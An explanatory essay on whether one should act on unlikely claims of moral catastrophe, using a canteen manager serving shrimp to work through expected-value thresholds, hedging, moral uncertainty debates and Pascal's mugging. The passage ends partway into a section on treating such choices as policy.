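# Whether to act on unlikely claims that one is causing a moral catastrophe

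## The question and the terms needed to answer it

People sometimes argue that an ordinary practice is a grave wrong on a vast scale. Philosophers disagree about how to respond when such a claim seems unlikely but possible, and the question involves both ethics and decision theory.

Suppose the manager of a university canteen serves shrimp once a week, and a campaigner tells her that the dish inflicts suffering on millions of creatures. She thinks this is probably false. She doubts that shrimp feel anything and suspects that it would not matter much if they did, but she cannot rule the claim out.

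The number, at least, is no exaggeration. According to Fishcount's *Wild caught shrimp numbers*, farms produced 7.4 million tonnes of shrimp and prawns in 2020, or about 450 billion animals, which works out at roughly 60 to the kilogram. If the canteen gets through 80 kilograms a week for 50 weeks a year, that makes 240,000 shrimp a year and 2.4 million in ten years. (The tonnage refers to whole animals, so if she buys her shrimp peeled the true figure is higher.)

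### Four things she could do

The question "should I take this seriously?" is too vague, because she could respond to the claim in at least four ways. She can ignore it and leave the menu unchanged. She can investigate, perhaps by spending an afternoon reading about shrimp nervous systems. She can hedge, which means changing her conduct to reduce the risk of wrongdoing without being convinced that it is wrong. For example, she could switch from a supplier that leaves shrimp to die in an ice slurry to one that stuns them electrically before killing them. Or she can comply in full and do everything she would be obligated to do if the claim were true.

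A yes or no answer doesn't make clear which of these she is accepting or refusing. If she says no, meaning that she won't drop the dish, she may also talk herself out of the afternoon's reading, which is a much smaller commitment. If she says yes, meaning only that the claim deserves an afternoon of her time, the campaigner may think she has promised to change the menu.

Hedging can involve a large change. Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives the example of someone who turns vegan while still unsure whether animals matter morally at all. Full compliance goes further, because it includes everything a recognised wrong would require. Williams thinks that a society which discovered it had been committing a wrong would have to stop and then compensate the victims. For the manager, full compliance would mean no longer serving shrimp, pressing the university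 to stop buying them elsewhere, and trying to make up for the years of shrimp already served.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch distinguishes investigating from hedging in his framework for animals whose sentience (capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure) is in doubt. *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) recommends replacing the question "Is it sentient?" with the question of whether an animal is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) defines a sentience candidate as a being for which the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to let people design precautions. Anyone whose decisions put a candidate at risk of suffering must consider which precautions are proportionate. An investigation priority does not meet the standard for a candidate,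 but further research could plausibly make it one, and human activity affects it in ways that would then matter.

Under Birch's framework, crabs, lobsters and some shrimps are candidates, but the suborder Dendrobranchiata, which includes about nine in ten farmed shrimp, is only an investigation priority. So if the canteen buys ordinary farmed shrimp, on Birch's view the campaigner's claim is a reason for research and does not yet oblige anyone to weigh precautions for the animals. But Birch also proposes a mild precaution for both groups, which is that companies farming them should need a licence and a code of good practice where no welfare rules exist.

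### What counts as a moral catastrophe

The campaigner is alleging what Williams calls a moral catastrophe, which is serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility. When the wrong consists in harming someone, "serious" means closer to death or slavery than to insult or inconvenience. A single wrongful execution is too small in scale to count. Responsibility must extend to many members of society, as blame for American slavery extends to people who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced. If the campaigner is right, the manager is in roughly the same position as those buyers, because she pays for shrimp to be killed even though she doesn't kill them herself.

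Williams's rough yardstick for scale is a wrong comparable to victimising a million people a year. He applies it to pigs. If a pig is even a hundredth as conscious as a human being, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then the hundred million pigs that Americans slaughter each year meet the yardstick. For shrimp, Romero Waldhorn and Autric (2022) estimate in *Shrimp* that farms kill about 440 billion a year, with a 90% range of 300 to 620 billion. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed decapod crustaceans* gives a wider range for 2022, 230 to 780 billion. At 440 billion, a shrimp would need to count for only one 440,000th of a person to meet the yardstick. This isn't evidence that a shrimp counts for anything, but it explains why shrimp appear in arguments about catastrophe, because at this scale almost any weight above zero is enough.

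Williams also assumes that a person can commit a grave wrong without knowing it. Some philosophers hold instead that morality never condemns an innocent mistake. If they are right, the manager has much less to worry about, at least if the evidence available to her does not reveal the wrong. Williams argues that some unidentified catastrophe is probably under way. The manager's problem is narrower because someone has named the practice and she has to decide about it.

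### Credence, stakes and cost

Three quantities describe her position. Her credence in the claim, *p*, is how likely she thinks it is to be true, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The stakes, *S*, are how much harm she is doing if the claim is true. The sacrifice, *c*, is what she would give up by changing her conduct, such as a popular dish and the money it brings in.

*S* covers only the harm that the manager's own purchases cause. That is something like 240,000 animals a year, or fewer if the farms would have sold some of those shrimp to somebody else anyway. It is easy to get *S* wrong by using the industry's 440 billion, which the campaigner may quote.

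A person's *p* may also fail to fit her evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* distinguishes what a person ought to do given her beliefs from what she ought to do given her evidence, and in that case the two differ. A manager who makes money on shrimp has a motive to think they feel nothing. If that motive produced her low *p*, that *p* is a poor guide to what she should do.

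The usual way to combine such quantities is expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The encyclopedia illustrates it with a case from Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, is treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a complete cure has a value of 100, death −100 and partial relief 90, then B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has 90. Jill should therefore prescribe A, although she is certain that one of the other drugs would do better.

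Hedging in the canteen can work the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers on a single scale, that *p* = 0.05, *S* = 300 and the cost of full compliance is *c* = 10. Suppose also that buying stunned shrimp costs 2 and removes 60% of the harm, and that an inquiry costing 1 would settle the question.

| Response | Loss if the claim is true | Loss if it is false | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
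| Ignore | 300 | 0 | 15 |
| Hedge (buy stunned shrimp) | 122 | 2 | 8 |
| Comply in full | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Investigate, then ignore or comply | 11 | 1 | 1.5 |

Hedging has a lower expected loss than complying or ignoring, even though complying is better than hedging if the claim is true and ignoring is better if it is false. The last row overstates the value of investigating, because no inquiry open to a canteen manager would settle whether shrimp suffer. The ranking of the other rows depends heavily on *p*. At *p* = 0.01, ignoring has a slightly lower expected loss than hedging (3 against 3.2), while at *p* = 0.2, complying has by far the lowest. It is also contested whether she ought to minimise expected loss at all.

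In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018), Jeff Sebo compares three policies for beings that may be sentient: treat them as non-sentient, treat them as sentient, or multiply the probability that they are sentient by the moral value they would have if they were. He finds the first less plausible than the other two. The third uses expected-value reasoning and can recommend a hedge. None of the policies settles whether the manager should find out more before she decides.

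### Doubt about facts and doubt about morality

So far *p* has stood for a single doubt, but the manager has at least two: whether shrimp feel pain, and whether and how much their pain matters. Biologists can study the first, but the second is a moral question that no experiment will answer. Philosophers call uncertainty about what is right or who matters "moral uncertainty", to distinguish it from uncertainty about ordinary facts.

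There is substantial doubt about whether farmed shrimps feel pain. In *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) assessed crabs, lobsters, shrimps and their relatives against eight criteria for pain. They had high or very high confidence that true crabs meet five of them, but found the case weaker for penaeid shrimps, the family that most shrimp farms raise. *The Shrimp Bet*, a sceptical essay, reviews the evidence on the main farmed species, the whiteleg shrimp. This species has receptors for harmful stimuli, and a local anaesthetic reduces its thrashing when farmers cut off an eyestalk, a common procedure to speed up maturation. But the brain regions that other decapods use for learning and memory look shrunken in this species, and a close relative did not rub or groom itself after exposure to strong acid and alkali. Commenters on the essay replied that small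 brain structures can work well and that null results are common in studies of animal behaviour.

Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises all decapods as sentient, but this does not settle whether shrimps are. In the review that informed the Act, *Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans*, Birch, Browning and colleagues (2021) found very little evidence of sentience in penaeid shrimps. They recommended covering them anyway, because a law that protected only some shrimps would cause confusion.

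The campaigner is right only if shrimp feel pain and that pain matters enough to make the practice a grave wrong. Suppose the manager gives the first condition a probability of 0.2, and the second a probability of 0.5 if the first is true. Then *p* = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. An afternoon spent reading about the biology might change the first probability but would not change the second.

Williams thinks hedging can make sense whether a person is unsure how sentient an animal is or unsure how sentient it has to be before it matters. Several philosophers, among them Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden, disagree about the second doubt, which is a moral one. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, what a person ought to do depends on her beliefs or evidence about the facts and on the *true* moral principles, whatever she believes about those principles.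 In the canteen case, their view replaces the 0.5 with either 1 or 0, and the manager does not know which. Weatherson's reason is that someone guided by her moral credences cares about rightness as such, which he considers a kind of fetish, when she should care about the things that make acts right or wrong. The obvious reply is that the manager has to decide somehow, and her uncertain beliefs are all she has to go on.

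Those who accept the reply often extend expected value to moral theories. They calculate an option's expected choiceworthiness by weighting each theory's verdict on it by their credence in that theory, then adding the results. This requires a common scale for comparing the theories' verdicts, which Hedden thinks nobody can supply. The manager's factual doubt does not raise this difficulty, so it matters whether her *p* is low mainly because of factual or moral doubt.

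### Extortion without a threat

A threat comes from someone who will cause the harm unless the agent complies. A bare assertion states that a harm exists but gives no reasons to believe it. A sincere argument gives such reasons, and the speaker believes the harm is real.

The canteen's campaigner is arguing sincerely, and so is the charity Shrimp Welfare Project. Its *Are Shrimps Sentient?* holds that a non-negligible chance of sentience is enough reason to consider an animal's interests, and that lack of full certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures. "Extortion" seems a harsh word for such arguments, and it is probably wrong for the charity's argument as stated. The word applies only in a limited sense. Extortion by argument means getting an agent to change her conduct by asserting a harm so large that its size substitutes for evidence, whatever the speaker's motives.

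One way to check is to suppose that weaker evidence lowered the manager's *p* a thousandfold and the campaigner then claimed a harm, *S*, a thousand times larger. If she would give up the dish just as readily, weak evidence no longer limits what she will do, and a liar could persuade her as easily as an honest charity could. Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment of this kind, in which a stranger nobody would trust wins money by naming an enormous harm or reward without any evidence.

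*The Shrimp Bet* raises a milder version of the worry. If a small chance of sentience and a large number of animals are enough reason to protect shrimp, they are also enough reason to protect insects, which are more numerous and for which the evidence of sentience is better. The essay cites an estimate that farming and its side effects kill about 3.5 quadrillion insects a year, so replacing the shrimp with fruit salad may also need justification.

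The manager can go wrong in two ways. She can ignore a true claim and keep doing the harm *S* year after year with a clear conscience. Or she can act on any claim she hears, in which case she incurs *c* for shrimp, then for insects, then for whatever the next caller names, and the person with the largest number decides what the canteen serves. If she dismissed every such claim, she would never make the second error, but she would make the first whenever a claim was true. She could also be right to drop the shrimp but have reached that decision by a rule she ought not to follow.

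## The argument that a small chance of catastrophe is enough

The simplest argument for changing the menu does not require the manager to believe the campaigner. She only has to compare two expected losses. If she goes on serving shrimp, she does harm *S* if the claim is true and no harm if it is false, so her expected loss is *p* × *S*. If she changes, she gives up *c* in either case. She should therefore change whenever

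*pS* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c*/*S*.

Suppose *S* is 1,000 and *c* is 5. Then *c*/*S* is 0.005, so she must drop the dish if her credence is above 0.5%. At a credence of 2%, keeping the dish has an expected loss of 20, four times the loss from dropping it, although she is 98% sure that she is doing nothing wrong.

The credence above which she must give up the dish depends only on the ratio of its value to the stakes. If the dish were worth 200 to her instead of 5, the threshold would be 20%. If it were still worth 5 but the stakes were a million instead of a thousand, the threshold would be one in 200,000.

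The formula assumes that changing removes all of the harm. When a change removes only a fraction *r* of it, the threshold rises to *c*/(*rS*). A small credence can still justify a low-cost precaution without justifying full compliance. In the earlier canteen example, *S* was 300, and stunned shrimp cost 2 and removed 60% of the harm, so buying them beats doing nothing once *p* exceeds 2/(0.6 × 300), or about 1.1%. Dropping shrimp altogether costs a further 8 and removes the remaining 120 of harm, so that extra step is worth taking only when *p* exceeds 8/120, or about 6.7%.

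The formula also assumes that changing carries no risk of a different wrong, and that she weighs losses in proportion to their size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that expected utility theory does not require the second assumption, because an agent may be averse to risk. Here risk aversion would probably strengthen the case for changing, since the large possible loss comes from carrying on.

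### Speeding round a blind corner

People already act on small chances of serious harm. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, a post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog at Oxford, the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of speeding round a blind corner. The driver will probably not hit anyone, but she ought not to speed, because there is some chance that she will hit someone, and that would be very bad.

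MacAskill thinks the same reasoning applies when the doubt is about morality. He argues that someone who thinks killing animals for food is probably permissible should not be certain of it, and that if she is mistaken, the wrong is comparable to murder. Killing the animal could not bring a moral benefit of similar size, so she ought not to do it. He makes the same argument against abortion for reasons of convenience and against spending money on luxuries instead of on fighting extreme poverty, which may be about as wrong as walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019), a journal article with the same title as the post, MacAskill reports that other philosophers have also claimed that considering moral uncertainty gives robust lessons on some practical issues, despite widespread moral disagreement.

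A commenter called Simon noticed a gap in the argument. The driver should slow down because there is a reasonable chance that she will kill someone, whereas the examples about meat, abortion and luxuries start only from the claim that one shouldn't be certain. Nobody can be certain that driving to school at 20 miles an hour on a straight road will kill no one, and MacAskill presumably doesn't want parents to stop doing it. Simon also asked whether MacAskill, if he were the booking agent for Simon's garage band, would hire Wembley Stadium in case the band became famous by the summer.

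Simon is right that a lack of certainty is not enough. Under the rule, *p* has to exceed a particular number, and a careful parent's chance of killing someone is too small to justify keeping the child at home. The stadium is a bad idea also because hiring it is very expensive and turning fans away is not a catastrophe. So MacAskill's examples need an estimate of *p*. Another commenter, Nick, thought it overconfident to put any of the three claims below 1%, because moral disagreement implies a lot of moral error and because people's convictions on these issues partly reflect political allegiance. A third, Dave, answered that Nick had no right to set other people's probabilities. That may be so, but if Nick's reasons are good, a credence far below 1% fits the evidence badly, whoever holds it. And when the harm at stake is 200 times the burden of acting, as in the example above, 1% is already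 twice the threshold.

### Why a good objection leaves some risk

The manager might say that she has found a convincing objection to the campaigner's argument. Moller (2011), in *Abortion and Moral Risk*, explains why this does not settle the question. His example is the Deprivation Argument against abortion, which holds that killing someone is normally wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future. Killing a foetus deprives it of a comparable future, so the argument concludes that this is deeply wrong too.

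Moller supposes that a reader has weighed this argument and finds the objections more plausible. One objection is that the foetus has no such future to lose. According to psychological theories of personal identity, someone remains the same person over time because chains of memories and intentions connect the earlier self to the later one. No such chains connect a foetus to a child, so the child's future was never the foetus's own. But the objection fails if people are organisms, as the rival theory of animalism holds, because the foetus is probably the same organism as the later child.

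Another objection relies on a thought experiment by Judith Thomson, in which a third party forces an innocent person to keep a stranger, a violinist, alive with her body. Many people think she may disconnect herself, and infer that a pregnant woman may withdraw her support from a foetus even if it has rights. Moller compares this with a case in which a traveller in the middle of nowhere, who has put his life's savings into a Persian carpet, meets a stranger bleeding to death. Only the carpet will stop the bleeding, and people overwhelmingly think he must give it up. Their reactions to the two cases seem to depend on whether they see the helper and the victim as sharing one situation. A reader who relies on the violinist case therefore has to decide which of the two cases pregnancy resembles, and whether such reactions track anything that matters morally.

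A reader who decides that the objections win has answered some very hard questions. Her answer may settle what she should believe, but it doesn't make her certain. Suppose either objection alone would defeat the argument, and she is 80% confident in each. If her chances of error are independent, the chance that both objections fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, which is eight times the 0.5% threshold. The true figure could be lower, because the argument may have a flaw she hasn't thought of, or higher, if the same bad habit of thought makes her confident in both objections.

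Moller attributes the risk to the difficulty of the reasoning, not to the mere existence of an opposing argument or the fact that some people accept it. He imagines a husband who stakes everything on a company's stock after elaborate calculations and dismisses every argument that the price will fall. The husband may be right, and may have no reason to change his forecast, but he ought to admit that people often go wrong in such calculations.

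Knowing the facts does not remove the risk either. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", captained a slave ship before he became an abolitionist. He saw the cruelties of the trade himself while he still supported it, and he already held the religious beliefs one might expect to have changed his mind. Moller concludes that only Newton's moral view of those facts changed.

None of this yet gives anyone a reason to act differently. Moller quotes Simon May, who thinks that in politics such doubt should change nothing until somebody shows that the policy is mistaken. Moller responds with the example of Frank, the dean of a medical school, who can carry out some research by plan A or plan B. Plan A would save him a little paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee think plan B is permissible, but four of them think plan A is a moral catastrophe. Frank cannot look into the question himself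 and has no special reason to distrust anyone on the committee. If he chooses plan A to avoid the paperwork, he seems to take the risk of wrongdoing far too lightly, even though the majority supports him.

Frank relies on other people's reasoning, so Moller adds a case in which the agent reasons for herself. If Sally conceives a child now, it will be severely disabled, though its life will be worth living. If she waits a month, she will have a different, healthy child. Conceiving now would make nobody worse off, so she thinks it is slightly more likely than not to be permissible. But she also sees a large risk that it is deeply wrong, and waiting would be only slightly inconvenient. Moller thinks she is open to criticism, even from her own point of view, if she doesn't wait.

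Moller also rejects the opposite extreme, a ban on all moral risk. Such a ban would require people to ruin their lives to avoid a remote chance of a trivial wrong, and it would leave no permissible option when acting and refraining are both risky. He concludes that moral risk gives a reason against an act, but one that other considerations can outweigh. The strength of the reason depends on how likely the act is to be wrong, how wrong it would be and how much the agent must give up to avoid it, which correspond to *p*, *S* and *c*. It also depends on two factors missing from the formula, whether the agent is responsible for facing the choice and whether refraining has moral risks of its own. Moller thinks the risk is almost wholly on one side for an individual deciding whether to eat meat, and usually for one deciding whether to have an abortion. A legislator faces serious risk on both sides,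 because banning abortion would deeply wrong many women if abortion is in fact permissible.

When Moller presented the paper, he found audiences consistently more receptive if his main example was vegetarianism than if it was abortion. Someone can accept one conclusion and reject the other without inconsistency, since carrying a pregnancy to term is a far greater burden than giving up meat. But they have to point to a difference like that, and can't simply dismiss the form of reasoning in one case while relying on it in the other.

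### The demand for near certainty

Moller leaves open how strong the reason is in any given case. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) goes further in *What You Need to Refute Arguments With Astronomical Stakes*, posted on 31 October. The post argues that a decent objection is not enough for arguments that would have huge implications if correct: "You must be almost certain that they're wrong."

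One of the post's examples is the Manhattan Project, whose researchers apparently thought there was some chance that the first nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Being fairly sure that it would not was not enough to justify detonating it. Another example is a meat-eater who thinks that her purchases don't affect how much meat farmers produce, or that animals' interests count for little because they lack rational souls. Even if she is 90% sure that one of these objections is right, she is running a 10% risk of doing evil on the scale of a serial killer because she likes the taste of meat. The blogger thinks it about 75% likely that fish feel pain and a little over 50% likely that shrimp do, but would behave much the same if the figure for fish fell to 25%.

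When the stakes are high enough, the formula requires near certainty that the claim is false. An agent may carry on only if her confidence that it is false is at least 1 − *c*/*S*, which is 99.5% in the example with stakes of 1,000 and a cost of 5. An objection that she finds 90% convincing leaves *p* at 10%, twenty times the 0.5% limit. With stakes of only 20, she would need 75% confidence, which an ordinary good objection would provide. So anyone who demands near certainty must first show that *S* is enormous compared with *c*, and an objection to the size of *S* counts as much as an objection to the claim.

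The post's main application is to longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future. It gives a one-in-1,000 chance to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could sustain 10<sup>52</sup> digital minds. If a person's choice of career lowers the risk of human extinction by one in ten million, the product is 10<sup>42</sup> expected lives. This number is so large that discounting it for doubts about whether anyone can influence the far future makes almost no difference. In a comment, Anthony DiGiovanni rejected the calculation itself because he thinks people do not have precise expectations about such matters. If he is right, there may be no definite *p* to multiply.

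Bentham's Bulldog exempts views that are "extremely implausible", such as conspiracy theories about the end of the world, even when their advocates would win a debate. The exemption is sensible, but the formula doesn't include it. If a conspiracy theory has a probability of one in a billion and stakes of a trillion, then *pS* is 1,000, far more than a cost of 5. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't say how improbable a claim must be before one may ignore it, but elsewhere in the post treats a one-in-ten-million risk of disaster for the whole world as too large to ignore, so the cut-off would have to be very low.

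### Carrying the rule over to moral doubt

The driver at the blind corner is unsure about a fact. To apply the rule to moral doubt, the manager has to multiply her credence in a moral view by what is at stake if that view is correct. The standard method is to calculate expected choiceworthiness, where each theory's figure for an option measures how strong the moral reasons for choosing it are.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives the example of someone who can avoid a trivial social awkwardness only by lying. This person has, for illustration, a credence of one third in Kantian ethics, which forbids the lie, and two thirds in classical utilitarianism, which slightly favours it.

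| Option | Kantian ethics (credence 1/3) | Utilitarianism (credence 2/3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

She should tell the truth, even though she thinks it twice as likely that she ought to lie. The rule "change if *pS* exceeds *c*" is a special case of this calculation. It applies when carrying on does a harm of *S* according to one theory, and the only loss according to the other is the loss from changing, *c*.

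The calculation requires an exchange rate between the two theories, but neither theory supplies one. If both figures in the Kantian column are divided by 100, they become 0.1 and −1. A Kantian would see no difference, because the lie is still wrong and the proportions within the theory are the same. But truth-telling now has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.7 and lying has 1, so the agent should lie. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, raises the same difficulty with the case of pushing one person in front of a train to save five. The utilitarian thinks it wrong to let the five die and the Kantian thinks it wrong to push the one, but it is very hard to say whether the first wrong is as bad for the utilitarian as the second is for the Kantian.

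Using something on which the theories agree as a common measure may not work, because the result can depend on which point of agreement is chosen. MacAskill gave an example in the comments on his post. On one theory, helping friends and family is ten times as important as helping strangers, and on another everyone counts equally. Suppose a person gives each theory a credence of one half. If both theories give strangers a weight of 1, friends and family get an average weight of 5.5, and she should count them 5.5 times as much as strangers. If both theories instead give friends and family a weight of 10, strangers get an average weight of 5.5, and she should count friends and family only about 1.8 times as much as strangers.

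MacAskill and his co-authors Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord answer that many moral theories share a single scale of choiceworthiness that is independent of any one theory. Baker grants this for the sake of argument, since his main objection, fanaticism, arises even with a common scale. If the theories do share a scale, comparisons between them at least have correct answers. But the manager would still have to judge how bad a shrimp's death is on that scale under a given theory, and a campaigner who overstates that figure overstates *S*.

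### The externalist objection

Externalism is the view, mentioned earlier, that the true moral principles matter and a person's credence in them does not. If it is correct, such a calculation is unnecessary. Weatherson (2014) compares two people in *Running Risks Morally*. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle, which almost certainly contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. Martha would rather have steak than tofu. She has studied the biology and the philosophy and concluded that eating steak is not wrong. In the example she is right, but she isn't completely certain.

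Weatherson agrees that Carla must leave the syrup out, even if it turns out to be harmless. He denies that Martha must order the tofu. Carla risks poisoning people, whereas Martha knows what happens to the cow, and that treatment is in fact permissible.

Weatherson begins with a principle that might seem to support choosing the tofu, which is that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when the other is certainly permissible. Anyone sure of this principle who had the slightest doubt about eating meat could deduce that it was certainly wrong for her, so she could never remain merely doubtful. Weatherson rightly calls this absurd, but his objection does not refute the rule with *p*, *S* and *c*, under which a slight doubt may well leave the steak permissible.

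His deeper objection is that turning down the steak would be a kind of fetishism. In the example, Martha does not value the cow's interests above her dinner, and has no need to, so only a concern for rightness as such could make her refuse. A good person dives into a river simply because a child is drowning. He compares Martha to a man who is unmoved by paintings but has a colleague with a theory that appreciating beauty is part of a good life. The man thinks the theory is probably false. Weatherson thinks it is perfectly rational for the man to walk past the gallery, and a little perverse for him to go in.

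He also answers the case of Frank and the ethics committee. If the four dissenters know something about the effects of plan A that Frank does not, then Frank faces an ordinary factual risk and should heed it. If they know nothing extra and merely hold a different moral theory, he can ignore them. This is a good answer, since Moller's example works partly because it leaves out the dissenters' reasons. It helps less with Sally, who knows all the relevant facts. An externalist has to say that if her moral view is correct, she does nothing wrong by refusing to wait a month.

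Harman reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Barbara, a police officer, has promised to practise at a shooting range, but thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is moving around behind the targets. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother, but some speeches have led him to think there is a 10% chance that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. Each therefore has a 10% credence that keeping the promise would be gravely wrong. Barbara should not shoot, but Bob should plainly keep his promise, and his daughter could fairly resent him if he broke it out of moral caution.

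An argument about blame underlies these cases. If people ought to act on their moral credences, someone who is certain of a false moral view ought to act on it and is blameless for doing so. Harman thinks this is false of a mafioso who sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people, and she concludes that moral credences do not usually determine what a person ought to do. She admits that her premise about blame is controversial. Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, supports treating moral ignorance differently from factual ignorance, arguing that some facts may be impossible to discover, whereas moral truths are accessible in principle.

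Andrew Sepielli defends the cautious diner in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*. A person will drive to a shop that she thinks may be open. Martha can likewise be moved by the cow's interests themselves, to the degree that she thinks they may matter, so she needs no special devotion to rightness. Even if her motive were poor, it wouldn't follow that she ought to order the steak. Sepielli also develops the reply that an uncertain person has to decide somehow. If Martha sets her doubt aside, she takes what he calls a leap of faith, and it is hard to see why that would reveal a better motive than caution does. In *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting* (Sepielli, 2017), he replies to Harman that a rule for moral uncertainty specifies what counts as a person's best attempt to do what she has objective reason to do.

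Weatherson doubts that such rules can guide people as their defenders claim. Defenders disagree about which rule to follow: Ted Lockhart recommends the option most likely to be permissible, while Sepielli recommends the one with the highest expected moral value, and these sometimes conflict. An agent who cannot tell which of them is right needs another rule for that doubt, and perhaps another after that. Every theorist must eventually hold her to a standard that she may sincerely reject. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants guidance to depend only on the agent's own beliefs. But a rule can still help a person who is unsure about shrimp, even if it does not help her when she is unsure about the rule.

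Bob is the harder case for those who take moral doubt into account. Sepielli's version of the view can partly deal with it, because the probabilities in his rule are not simply the agent's own credences. If the speeches gave Bob no good reason to think that women shouldn't drive, his 10% credence doesn't count. The manager must likewise ask whether her evidence supports her credence. This doesn't help with a person who has good but misleading evidence for a terrible moral view. Either he should act on that view or he should follow a truth that he has reason to doubt, and both answers are uncomfortable.

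Even if the externalists are right, factual doubt still matters. Weatherson considers someone who believes that killing is wrong because it kills a soul, and who thinks there is a real chance that cows have souls. He says she acts immorally if she eats beef anyway. The same goes for the manager's doubt about whether shrimp feel pain. With her earlier probabilities of 0.2 for the pain and 0.5 for the moral claim, and stakes of 1,000, her expected loss from carrying on is 100, compared with a loss of 5 if she stops. On the externalist view, her expected loss from carrying on is 200 if the moral claim is true and zero if it is false.

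Externalism does not imply that the manager may carry on. Harman describes a slaveholder who is 90% sure that he has a duty to beat his slaves, and says that he ought to stop because beating them is wrong, whatever he believes. Likewise, if the pain of shrimp does matter enough, the manager ought to change the menu however much she doubts that it does, since even a 1% chance that shrimp feel pain would exceed the threshold.

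## How an agent that accepts the argument can be exploited

If the manager changes the menu whenever *pS* exceeds *c*, anyone who wants it changed can raise *S* just by claiming a larger number, without the evidence needed to raise *p*. Philosophers have mostly studied this weakness through Pascal's mugging.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a man who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on, in a tower of 7.6 trillion threes. The man's number has one more arrow and is far larger still.

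He is almost certainly lying, so *p* is tiny, but Yudkowsky argues that it isn't tiny enough to offset the stakes. He uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its initial probability for every extra binary digit in the program. A story about magic powers and a world outside this one requires a long program, so its initial probability is very low. But a short program can generate 3↑↑↑↑3, so naming that number instead of a modest one makes the program only slightly longer. The stakes can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Even if *p* were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

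*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and offers to bring back double its value tomorrow, then ten times. Pascal refuses. He puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal can reasonably answer that a man who might conceivably return with 100 livres is much less likely to return with 20,000, because he probably doesn't have it.

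The mugger then says he has magical powers and can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Before making an offer, he asks how likely Pascal thinks he is to keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. His wallet is worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion extra days would be a fair trade. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. The expected value is 10<sup>18</sup> × 10<sup>−16</sup> = 100 days, which is more than the one day the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over.

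Bostrom's mugger succeeds because Pascal commits to a credence before he hears the promised reward. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023), a sequel to the dialogue, Pascal compares this to a game of naming the higher number, which the second player can always win. This time he declines to give odds until he knows the reward. This protects him only if his credence then falls at least as fast as the reward rises, and it is disputed whether it should. The online essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that if his credence falls more slowly, the mugger can keep raising the reward until Pascal accepts.

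The essay also points out that the mugger can repeat the deal until Pascal is broke, or ask Pascal to spread the mugger's cult or help bomb buildings. The essay likens this to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off for certain. The comparison is slightly too strong, because each payment gives Pascal a tiny chance of an enormous gain. But he will almost certainly end up with nothing, and his own reasoning gives him no reason to stop.

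Yudkowsky would rather doubt his grasp of rationality than pay the five dollars, though in 2007 he could not satisfactorily explain why. He suggests that he may have an instinct to resist exploitation by arguments "anyone could make", and asks whether an AI without such instincts could be exploited.

If people could make an argument just as easily whether or not its conclusion were true, hearing it should hardly change anyone's mind. The mugger's argument is like that. The campaigner's is at least partly different because she can cite some biological evidence that shrimp suffer, and nobody could make the same case for paper napkins. But if the manager asks how many shrimp there are and ignores the biology, she is treating the campaigner's argument as if it were the mugger's.

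### From one choice to a policy

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post wrote that if he let very unlikely threats govern his decisions, anyone could "yank my chain" with a few unfounded assertions and a big enough number. He worried that once word got around that he had paid, he would have no acceptable outcomes left.

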